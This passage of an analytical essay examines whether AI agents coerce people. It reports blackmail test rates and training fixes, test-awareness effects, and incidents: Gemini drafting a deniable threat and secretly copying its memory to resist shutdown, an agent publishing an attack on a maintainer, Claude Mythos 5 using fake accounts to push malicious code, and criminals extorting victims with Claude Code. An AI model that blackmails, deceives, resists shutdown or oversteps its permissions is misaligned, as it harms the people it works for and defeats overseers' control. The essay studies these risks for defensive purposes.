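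The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the test. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
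| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation as the test barely helped. Explaining the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. But even then, training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. The model had apparently learned how to behave in situations like the test, but little that applied elsewhere. Such training can also make a model harder to assess, because the test no longer reveals a problem that still exists.

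The last row of the table is more encouraging. In those examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, and none involve an agent with an email account. Yet they worked as well as near-copies containing 28 times as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

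Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many just described difficult conversations with users.

### How much a score of zero means

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the near-copies, so a low blackmail rate is least informative for those two. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on the test but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

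Both models' responses also tended to identify the scenarios as tests. Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model's responses so often mentioned being in an evaluation that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in similar real situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers later suppressed the activity inside the model that represents being in a test. This is better evidence of the effect of awareness than the earlier comparison of 55.1% and 6.5%, because the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves. It suggests that the perfect score came partly from recognising the test. But 7% is still far below Claude Opus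 4's 96%, so recognition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, unless the suppression left much of the awareness in place.

Newer models may also have seen descriptions of the test in their training data, as Anthropic warned in a footnote cited by TyrunDemeg101, a commenter on a technology forum. This makes a blackmail rate of zero less impressive in a model released in 2026. It doesn't undermine the training experiments, because the models in them had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenario.

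### Failures that remain

In the summer 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They found agents that secretly sabotaged research, helped a founder hide a suspicious payment, mislabelled data to influence how developers trained later models, and coached a nervous employee to disclose confidential information. The follow-up doesn't give new blackmail rates for the other developers' models, so the evidence that blackmail has declined comes mostly from Claude models.

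One case did involve blackmail, but on behalf of a human user. The user wanted a fellow board member, Raj, to vote for an executive's pay package, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. The model found a restricted personnel note about Raj's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It then drafted an email containing a veiled threat, explaining that anyone but Raj would read it as a bland message about teamwork and that it was "entirely deniable".

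A threat like this might well be more effective than the blunt one Kyle received, because Raj would have nothing to show the police. The 2025 scoring, which checked for threatening words, might also have missed it. A low blackmail rate could therefore mean that a model makes fewer threats or that it makes subtler ones.

In another simulation, the user told Gemini to shut down. The model first copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to save them. When the user told it to remove the copy, it removed the public request and secretly made another. An agent that can preserve itself like this doesn't need to blackmail anyone, because its plan doesn't depend on a person giving in.

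These cases show that some models can blackmail people, but they are poor evidence of how often models do so or which developer's models are safest. This is because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios, testing them on particular models, until they found some.

### Whether blackmail could return

Developers keep training models after teaching them good behaviour, and some of that later training may reward bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their methods lasted through further training, but the training they used rewarded the model for being harmless.

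In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a harder case on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They taught it a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for breaking them. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. After this training, the versions with a constitution gave harmful answers to 85% to 91% of such requests, compared with 92% for the original model trained the same way. Before 92% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning still referred to the rules but included an argument that they did not apply.

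The researchers also ran a modified version of the 2025 scenarios. No model blackmailed anyone before the harmful training. Afterwards, every model that had learned to answer the disguised requests took harmful actions more often. The paper's examples are leaks of confidential documents, so this doesn't show that blackmail came back. Teaching the constitution hadn't helped on these scenarios even before the harmful training. Two of the three versions took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the original model.

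The study used one small model, and the researchers rewarded bad behaviour far more directly than a developer would. The result is still a reason to repeat blackmail tests after each round of training, because later training may undo good behaviour that a model learned earlier.

### Would Kyle have given in?

All of these experiments measured whether a model would attempt blackmail, and none put a real person in Kyle's position. In the 2025 scoring, a message counted as blackmail whether or not its reader would have taken the threat seriously.

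The number of successful threats depends on the number of attempts and the share of people who comply. Suppose one model sends threats in 96% of runs and 5% of recipients would give in, while another sends them in 12% of runs but writes more persuasively, so 40% would give in. Each would succeed about five times in 100 runs, even though the second model would look eight times safer in a test that counted only attempts. To measure compliance, researchers would need volunteers with something to lose, such as an invented secret and real money.

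The payment condition gives some idea of what Kyle should do. By complying, he would avoid the harm of having the affair exposed but lose whatever he would gain by replacing the old model.

Unlike victims of ransomware gangs and kidnappers, Kyle can have his extorter switched off. In a version of the scenario that Kutasov and colleagues quote, senior management had already approved the wipe, and the model had no access to any technical system beyond email. Kyle could ask for an immediate wipe without telling anyone why. The agent could then expose him only if it had already sent or scheduled the messages.

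If he complies, he keeps an agent that can reveal his affair and has already threatened to. He can't verify that it will stay silent, and it would have the same reason to threaten him the next time the company wanted to replace it. The emails about the affair would also still be in the archive, where someone else might find them.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that exposure would cost Kyle $500,000. The chance of exposure is 10% if he cuts off the agent at once, and 40% over the following years if he gives in. Giving in would raise his expected loss by $150,000, so he should refuse even if the agent asks for almost nothing. But if he can't cut off its access in time, and refusing means a 90% chance of exposure, giving in is worth up to $250,000 to him. Keeping an old email assistant for a while would probably cost much less than that. In this example, his decision depends mainly on how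 quickly he can revoke the agent's access.

Kyle could also pretend to comply. If he cancels the 5 p.m. wipe and has someone quietly cut off the agent's access that evening, he loses almost nothing and may avoid exposure. Neither he nor the agent can make the other keep a promise. If a test recorded only whether Kyle cancelled the wipe, this would count as successful blackmail, even though the agent had gained only a few hours.

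The agent might not carry out its threat either. Once the wipe is certain, exposing the affair no longer helps the agent survive, so a purely strategic agent would have little reason to do it. Kyle shouldn't rely on this, since Claude Sonnet 3.6 told his wife about the affair without demanding anything.

A frightened person with only minutes to act might not work any of this out. Kyle might assume that the agent had already prepared the emails, or avoid calling the IT department for fear that they would read the message. Shame and haste could push him to give in, as they may push victims of sexual extortion, though unlike those victims he can switch off his blackmailer.

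## Real incidents of AI agents pressuring or extorting people

Kyle Johnson was fictional, but AI agents have since pressured real people. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. In July another agent invented several people to press a different developer into accepting malicious code. Apparently nobody had told either agent to pressure anyone. Neither case was extortion, because neither agent threatened harm if the developer refused. But criminals directing AI agents have stolen data and demanded money for it.

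### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request, a proposed code change that takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. The change was small and meant to make matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

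The post complained that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media. It was about 1,100 words long and contained some factual errors.

Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he refused the code because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, which volunteers have to review. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

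The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh informally estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his account or the full discussion. The post seems to have persuaded some strangers, who had nothing at stake, but not the one person who could accept the code.

### What the operator had told the agent

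The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After people objected to the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

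Each OpenClaw agent has a "soul" document, a text file that describes its personality. This agent's document described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to leak private information. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. It had no instructions to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

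The agent was also allowed to edit the file. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared, so the agent may have written the instruction that best explains its own behaviour.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The pull request, the attack and the apology came within a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and the long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

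That is good evidence that an AI wrote the text, but much weaker evidence that the agent acted alone, because an operator could have set off the same burst of activity with a five-word message. The operator could contact the agent throughout those 59 hours, has released no logs of their messages, and would look worse if the attack had been deliberate. 404 Media also points out that a lot of activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, came from people pretending to be agents.

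Shambaugh's best argument that the agent acted on its own is that it apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to stir up trouble. But an operator might also have decided to stop after unexpectedly attracting news coverage. A probability of about 75% that the agent acted on its own seems reasonable, but only as a rough estimate.

### Retaliation more than a threat

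Anthropic's summer 2026 follow-up to its blackmail tests describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. He also thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. That may well have been the aim, but unlike Claude's message to Kyle, the post contained no threat or promise. MJ Rathbun had already published it and did not offer to remove it if Shambaugh changed his mind.

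Accepting the code could have done little for Shambaugh, because the harm had already happened. In the payment condition, p1 and p0 were about equal, so complying wasn't worthwhile however small the demand. Even if the agent had deleted its post, that wouldn't have fully reversed the damage, because Ars Technica had already covered the dispute. Its article contained quotes that Shambaugh never wrote, which Ars Technica later admitted were fabricated by AI.

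An attack like this can still put pressure on someone who expects another one. Schelling's extorter carries out the first small part of the harm for this reason. But the agent announced no further attacks, and its apology suggested that none would follow.

The post may have put more pressure on other maintainers than on Shambaugh. A volunteer who has read about his experience might accept a mediocre change from an agent to avoid a fight. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and it would be hard to detect, since a maintainer who gives in is unlikely to say so.

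### Fake accounts in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several of them could attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. These conditions differ from those in the products Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the public.

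One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In its most serious run, it failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then decided that a public software project unrelated to the test might offer another way in. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted a malicious change, and used several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it.

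An outside developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent then used a fake account to defend the change. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to restore the malicious code. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

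Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI hadn't forbidden it. Faulty instructions also put the intended solution off limits, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The faulty instructions can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because AISI says that agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

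Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. This figure doesn't measure how often it pressured people. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across all the models it tested, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and most came from one sustained effort by one agent. A single effort, especially one made under such unusual conditions, can't show how often such pressure would occur.

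The agent also relied on lies instead of threats. A maintainer who believed the fake users would have approved the change because it looked harmless and popular, not because he was afraid to refuse. Inspecting the code was enough to defeat the deception, but it would not have protected him from a threat to release something damaging about him.

### What the October investigations found

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the run with a simulator in place of the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious change, and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had no part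 in the test.

| Added to the summary | What Mythos 5 did in the replays |
|---|---|
| About four edits | When asked, usually said that attacking would do harm and was out of scope, but still attacked |
| All 16 edits | Attacked in every sample |
| All 16 edits and an instruction not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |

The model could therefore give the right answer about the maintainer and still attack. An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm, though it failed in 12% of the samples. This suggests that people targeted by such an agent may achieve very little by telling it that they are real and that it is hurting them.

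Some reporting has confused these replays with the original incident. Constantin opens by saying that Mythos 5 kept attacking real people after learning that they were real, but the researchers added that information in October's replays, where nobody could be harmed. AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

Mythos 5 often reasoned its way to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All of the invalid arguments supported that conclusion. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

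A smaller model summarises Mythos 5's reasoning for human readers. The Record reports that in the logs of the July run, this smaller model briefly appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they suspected a test. Models that scored zero in the blackmail tests may also have behaved well for that reason.

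The replays also don't measure how often a model would begin such an attack, because they started when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the malicious code. An agent that has already spent hours on a plan may be harder to stop than one still choosing between plans.

### Why the maintainers could refuse

Both maintainers controlled what the agents wanted and could withhold it by doing nothing. Code enters a project like matplotlib only if a maintainer approves it, so an ignored request fails. By contrast, a company whose files are locked loses more every day it does nothing.

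Refusing also did the maintainers little harm compared with giving in. Matplotlib worked well without the agent's change. In the British case, the worst the fake users could do was complain more, while approving the code could have harmed everyone who used the software. That harm is part of K, the other costs of complying, and it would have far outweighed any relief from the complaints.

Other people could see the pressure and help. Shambaugh discussed the change with other maintainers and published his own version of events. In the British case, someone outside the project warned the maintainer, and a member of the public opened the suspicious code in a secure, isolated environment. A teenager whose blackmailer writes only to them has no such help, and asking for it may reveal the secret.

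The agents had also found nothing their targets needed to hide. MJ Rathbun's post was unpleasant, but Shambaugh could answer it in public. If the agent had found evidence of an affair, answering in public would itself have caused some of the damage.

The maintainer's refusal in the British case was less certain than the outcome suggests. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer could easily refuse once someone had noticed that the code was malicious, but a tired volunteer might have missed this and approved a plausible change that several friendly users seemed to want.

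These two refusals can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often people comply. The attack on Shambaugh happened only because he had refused. AISI discovered the other case itself, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems. Outside a monitored test, a maintainer who gave in over a harmless change would have little reason to report it.

### Criminals who extort with AI agents

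In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

All 17 attacks took place within about a month. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that this would previously have taken perhaps a team of sophisticated criminals. He said one person could now do it with the help of agents, and that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also describes a criminal selling ransomware made with AI.

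In these cases, a person chose to commit the crime and stood to collect the money, so this isn't evidence that a model will extort people on its own. The victims faced ordinary data-theft extortion, with a believable threat and a doubtful promise, and neither depended much on whether a person or an agent wrote the demand.

The size of the demands and the number of victims don't show how much the criminal earned. Coveware reported that 19% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 when attackers only stole data. At that rate, about three of the 17 victims would have paid. The true number could easily be lower, since some were government bodies, which may be unwilling or forbidden to pay.

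### What agents change for the extorter

An extorter who saves labour can make money even if few victims pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attack costs $20,000 in labour and the average payment is $200,000. The criminal breaks even if 10% of victims pay. If an agent cuts the cost of each attack to $4,000, he breaks even at 2%. Falling payment rates therefore discourage him less than they would a gang with staff to pay.

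The extortionist can also attack more victims with an agent, so he may receive more payments even if a smaller share of victims pay. If he used to attack 20 organisations a year and a fifth paid, he received four payments. With an agent he might attack 100, and even if only a tenth paid, he would receive ten.

Agents could also help an extortionist decide how much to demand. Gangs already look through a victim's accounts and insurance policies before making a demand, but reading thousands of files takes time. An agent could read them for every victim and estimate what each would be willing to pay.

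Suppose there are ten victims, and the most each would pay is $100,000 for the first, $200,000 for the second, and so on up to $1 million. A criminal who doesn't know their limits does best by demanding about $500,000 from everyone. Six pay, and he collects $3 million. If he knew each victim's limit, he could ask for slightly less than that, and all ten would pay a total of nearly $5.5 million. The payment rate would rise from 60% to 100% without any victim becoming more frightened or trusting. Real criminals fall between these extremes, because most already adjust their demands to the victim's revenue.

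On the other hand, cheap labour may make an extorter's promise less credible. When one person can do the work of a gang, more extorters will be newcomers with no record of keeping their word, and negotiators will have no past cases to consult. If the invented data-theft victim in the first section thought that paying a newcomer would reduce the risk of publication by only half as much, the most she would pay would drop from $300,000 to $150,000, well below the largest demands in the 2025 case.

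There is good evidence that agents save criminals work, but not that they make victims more likely to pay. Coveware's overall payment rate was lower in mid-2026 than when Anthropic published its account, which doesn't suggest a large effect. But the rate combines attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't, and it might have fallen further without AI. A fair test would compare similar victims facing similar demands, some from criminals using agents and some from criminals working by hand. This would be difficult because victims often can't tell who or what wrote a ransom note.

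## When an AI agent could coerce its operator or user

Scott Shambaugh could ignore the agent MJ Rathbun because he had never given it anything. An agent works for its operator, who deploys it and sets its permissions, and its user, who gives it tasks or relies on its work. These people have usually given it a lot, such as passwords, files and a mailbox.

The payment condition, R + K < (p1 − p0) × L, also applies to operators and users. Giving in makes sense only if the loss from doing so is smaller than the expected harm it prevents.

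### What an agent could harm

An agent could stop working, damage files, misuse money or reveal secrets. The harm would depend on what the agent can access and how easily the victim could replace what it took away.

Agents can do more than they used to. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,000 tools that connect agents to other software. Over 16 months, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of these tools do medium-stakes jobs such as editing files, but some make financial transactions.

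Many companies give agents more access than their work requires. In a survey covered by SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 94% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 32.7% said they limited agents to the minimum access needed. A personal agent may have even more. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues point out in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun, can by default reach every file, login and service on the computer where its owner installs it.

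People also tell AI their secrets. In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told no one else. In the same poll, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages without oversight. To blackmail someone, an agent needs both a secret and a way to send it to others. The poll doesn't show how many people have given one agent both.

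There is less evidence on how far people depend on agents. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. In the same survey, 38% of employed adults used them for work and one in ten adults used them for emotional support. But a daily user of one chatbot can usually open another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of 30 widely used agents let customers choose between models from different companies. An agent's threat to stop working would therefore usually be weak. A threat to reveal a secret is stronger, because the agent still has the secret after the user switches to another.

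### Acting after the victim cuts off access

A threat is empty if the victim can disconnect the agent before it acts. Usually this is possible in principle. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a review of permission systems, found that most of the five commercial agents it examined let users change or withdraw permissions later. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. Four others act without supervision but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once, so stopping one also interrupts the work of the others.

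Companies may need longer to stop an agent than a user who can press a button. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, 26% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 5% said they could not identify or stop one at all. Okta sells software for managing access, so it benefits from alarming results. But a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also found that detecting and responding to incidents involving agents took hours or days.

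Companies often don't give each agent its own account. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations run agents on shared or generic accounts, and 31% let them operate under a person's identity. Closing a shared account also stops everything else that uses it. Companies also forget about old agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that companies had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, some of which left working logins behind.

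Agents can also replace a communication channel they lose. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes OpenAI agents that used a makeshift message board to share information during testing. Staff wiped the board by accident while fixing an outage, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. The staff hadn't known the board existed, so this doesn't show that agents can survive a deliberate shutdown. But someone who closes one of an agent's accounts can't be sure that it has no others.

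An agent that has lost all access can still frighten someone who doesn't know the access is gone. An agent that still has access can send a message revealing a secret faster than anyone can revoke that access, although it loses its leverage once the secret is out.

### A promise that nobody can check

An agent may fail to delete a secret even when it tries. Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts and other tools, and invited 20 researchers to interact with them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's server.

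An agent might also give a secret to someone else. In the same study, one agent sent a list of 124 emails to a person who had no right to see them. Another refused to give out a Social Security number, then disclosed the full email that contained it. Even if a victim gave in to an agent like this, it could still reveal the secret to the next person who asked for information.

The victim may also be unable to find out what the agent has already copied. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 46% of respondents could not easily and completely list what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

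An agent's promise to keep quiet could be more credible than a data thief's, though, if the agent demands to stay in service. It then needs the victim's cooperation every day, which gives it a reason to stay silent, like the extorter in Shavell and Spier's model who expects another payment. But the victim has to keep meeting the demand indefinitely. If she still plans to replace the agent eventually, she only delays the point at which it has no reason to stay silent.

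### Demands that cost no money

A company that wants to pay a ransom usually needs approval from managers, a way to send cryptocurrency and perhaps its insurer's consent. But delaying an agent's replacement by a week might take only one email from one manager. There would be no payment for the finance department to notice, and the manager could easily give an innocent reason for the delay.

If the old system costs $2,000 a week more to run than the new one, a manager might also think that giving in would cost only that much. The other losses from complying (K) could be much larger, because the company would be leaving an agent that had just threatened someone in control of its accounts or customer records. It might also have to grant the same delay again the following week.

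Victims of sexual extortion also gave in to demands for images more often than to demands for money, though many of them were teenagers with little money to give.

### How an agent differs from a human extorter

An AI model can find damaging material cheaply. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated that searching the emails of 150 employees for sensitive data would cost roughly $60 to $100, or less than a dollar per person. An agent that already manages someone's mailbox may have read the material as part of its job. It could also know which secret the person most wants to hide, and from whom, while a criminal would have to guess.

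An agent can make more threats if each one takes little effort, but more threats make discovery more likely. If an agent threatened 50 people and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be about one in 200. These numbers are invented, and victims with something to hide might report less often.

A report about one agent could affect many others, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This shared reputation probably helps victims more than agents. A company that learned its model was blackmailing customers would probably withdraw or retrain it. In theory, a victim might trust an agent's promise because other copies had kept theirs, just as a record of releasing hostages helps a kidnapper, but people who have successfully bought silence don't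 advertise it.

Fear of prison probably stops many people from blackmailing a neighbour for $100. An agent can't go to prison, and one that is about to be replaced anyway may have little to lose by making a threat, which makes threats more likely. But models in the blackmail tests acted to avoid being replaced, so the prospect of a shutdown might deter some agents.

Agents also depend on infrastructure that other people control. The operator can close an agent's accounts, and the company that runs the model can refuse to serve it. This is probably the victim's biggest advantage, but it is smaller with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't switch off every copy, though whoever controls a computer can still shut down the copy running on it. Four of the six main agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues used an open-weight model.

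### Why persuasive skill is not evidence that threats work

AI models are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a political issue by text with an AI or a human. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

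None of this involved a threat. Unlike someone who has been persuaded to donate, a blackmail victim still doesn't want to do what the blackmailer asks. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion and coercion separately between AI agents and found that coercion had smaller and less consistent effects, though this may not be true of people.

The AI's advantage also came from making many checkable claims, which matters less in blackmail. It made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. A blackmailer needs the victim to believe one claim, that it can and will do the harm. More arguments won't give an agent the access it needs to carry out a threat, such as access to a mailbox.

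The stakes were also tiny, and the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading would matter less in blackmail, since the blackmailer may need the victim to give in only once.

An agent that makes threats could still use persuasive skill to convince its victim that exposure is certain or that it will keep its promise. People in the experiments were poor at spotting false claims, but unlike someone whose agent has just threatened them, they had no reason to distrust the other side.

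Studies of how people respond to demands from robots are closer to the question, but their results are mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one study in which people complied more when a robot used coercive language than when it offered a reward, and another in which people were less likely to accept punishment from a robot. We can't infer from either result what a person would do to keep an affair secret.

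### Two hypothetical cases

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent threatens to corrupt the records unless the company waits three months to replace it. Because the company has good backups, the damage would cost only $200,000. Its managers think there is a 20% chance of damage if they refuse and cut the agent off, and a 15% chance if they give in and leave it connected. Keeping the old agent would cost $15,000, plus $40,000 to supervise it closely.

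Suppose a man who lives alone uses a personal agent to manage his messages, including intimate ones that nobody else knows about. When he tries to cancel his $20 monthly subscription, the agent threatens to send the intimate messages to his family unless he keeps it for another year. He would pay $20,000 to prevent his family from seeing them. He thinks exposure is 50% likely if he refuses and 40% likely if he gives in.

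| | Company | User, as he sees it | User, if cutting off access works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of harm after refusing (p1) | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of harm after giving in (p0) | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Value of giving in | $10,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Cost of giving in (R + K) | $55,000 | $240 | $240 |

The company should refuse. The user would give in because the demand is so small, even though he barely trusts the agent. The last column shows what happens if he is wrong about his options. If revoking the agent's access would work nine times out of ten, giving in makes exposure more likely, because the agent stays connected to his messages for another year. Someone who understood the agent could tell him this, but to ask, he would have to admit he had something to hide.

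Shared authority matters most if the agent threatens an individual at the company. Suppose it threatens to reveal the finance manager's affair. The disclosure would harm him, while the delay would harm the company, so he might think he has very little to lose by giving in. But if two colleagues also have to approve the delay, he must persuade them without telling them the real reason. The agent would then have to coerce or fool three people, any of whom could report it.

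### Why coercion will usually fail

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay, even though they can't shut down the gang extorting them. Operators and users who can shut down an AI agent that threatens them have an even stronger reason to refuse, because giving in would leave the agent with access to everything it threatened to use.

Most agents also have limited opportunities to do serious harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents using its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, which also classified the actions, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer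 users, but they also interrupted it more often.

An agent can often get what it needs without a threat. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown to them in permission prompts, depending on how the system worked. This is worrying in itself, but it also means an agent would mainly need to threaten people who had already said no. Those people are probably harder to sway than average, and they would realize from a threat that something was badly wrong.

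### Why it will sometimes succeed

Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. An agent likewise needs only to send an email to reveal a secret.

Suppose that 10 million people have agents that know a damaging secret and can send messages, and that one in a million of these agents makes a threat each year. If a fifth of the victims gave in, the same share as the sexually extorted Australian teenagers who gave their extorters something, two of the ten threats would work. The first two numbers are invented, and there is no good reason to expect the third to hold for AI. But even if most threats failed, coercion could still succeed against a few people each year, and against more if agents became more willing to try it.

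Someone who gives in to protect a secret has a strong reason not to tell anyone, and an operator or developer can only shut down an agent if it knows the agent is making threats. The most exposed person is therefore probably someone like the hypothetical user, who has a secret and nobody to consult, and faces a demand that is easy to meet. A company with good backups and decisions that need several people's approval is much safer, though one of its managers could still be vulnerable at home.

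Giving in once could also make the next threat stronger. If the agent demands wider permissions instead of a subscription, granting them gives it more to threaten the victim with and makes it harder to remove. A teenager who sends an extorter another image similarly gives the extorter more leverage. Paying a ransom, by contrast, does not give the gang more control over the victim's computers.

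## Defences that make compliance with an AI agent less likely

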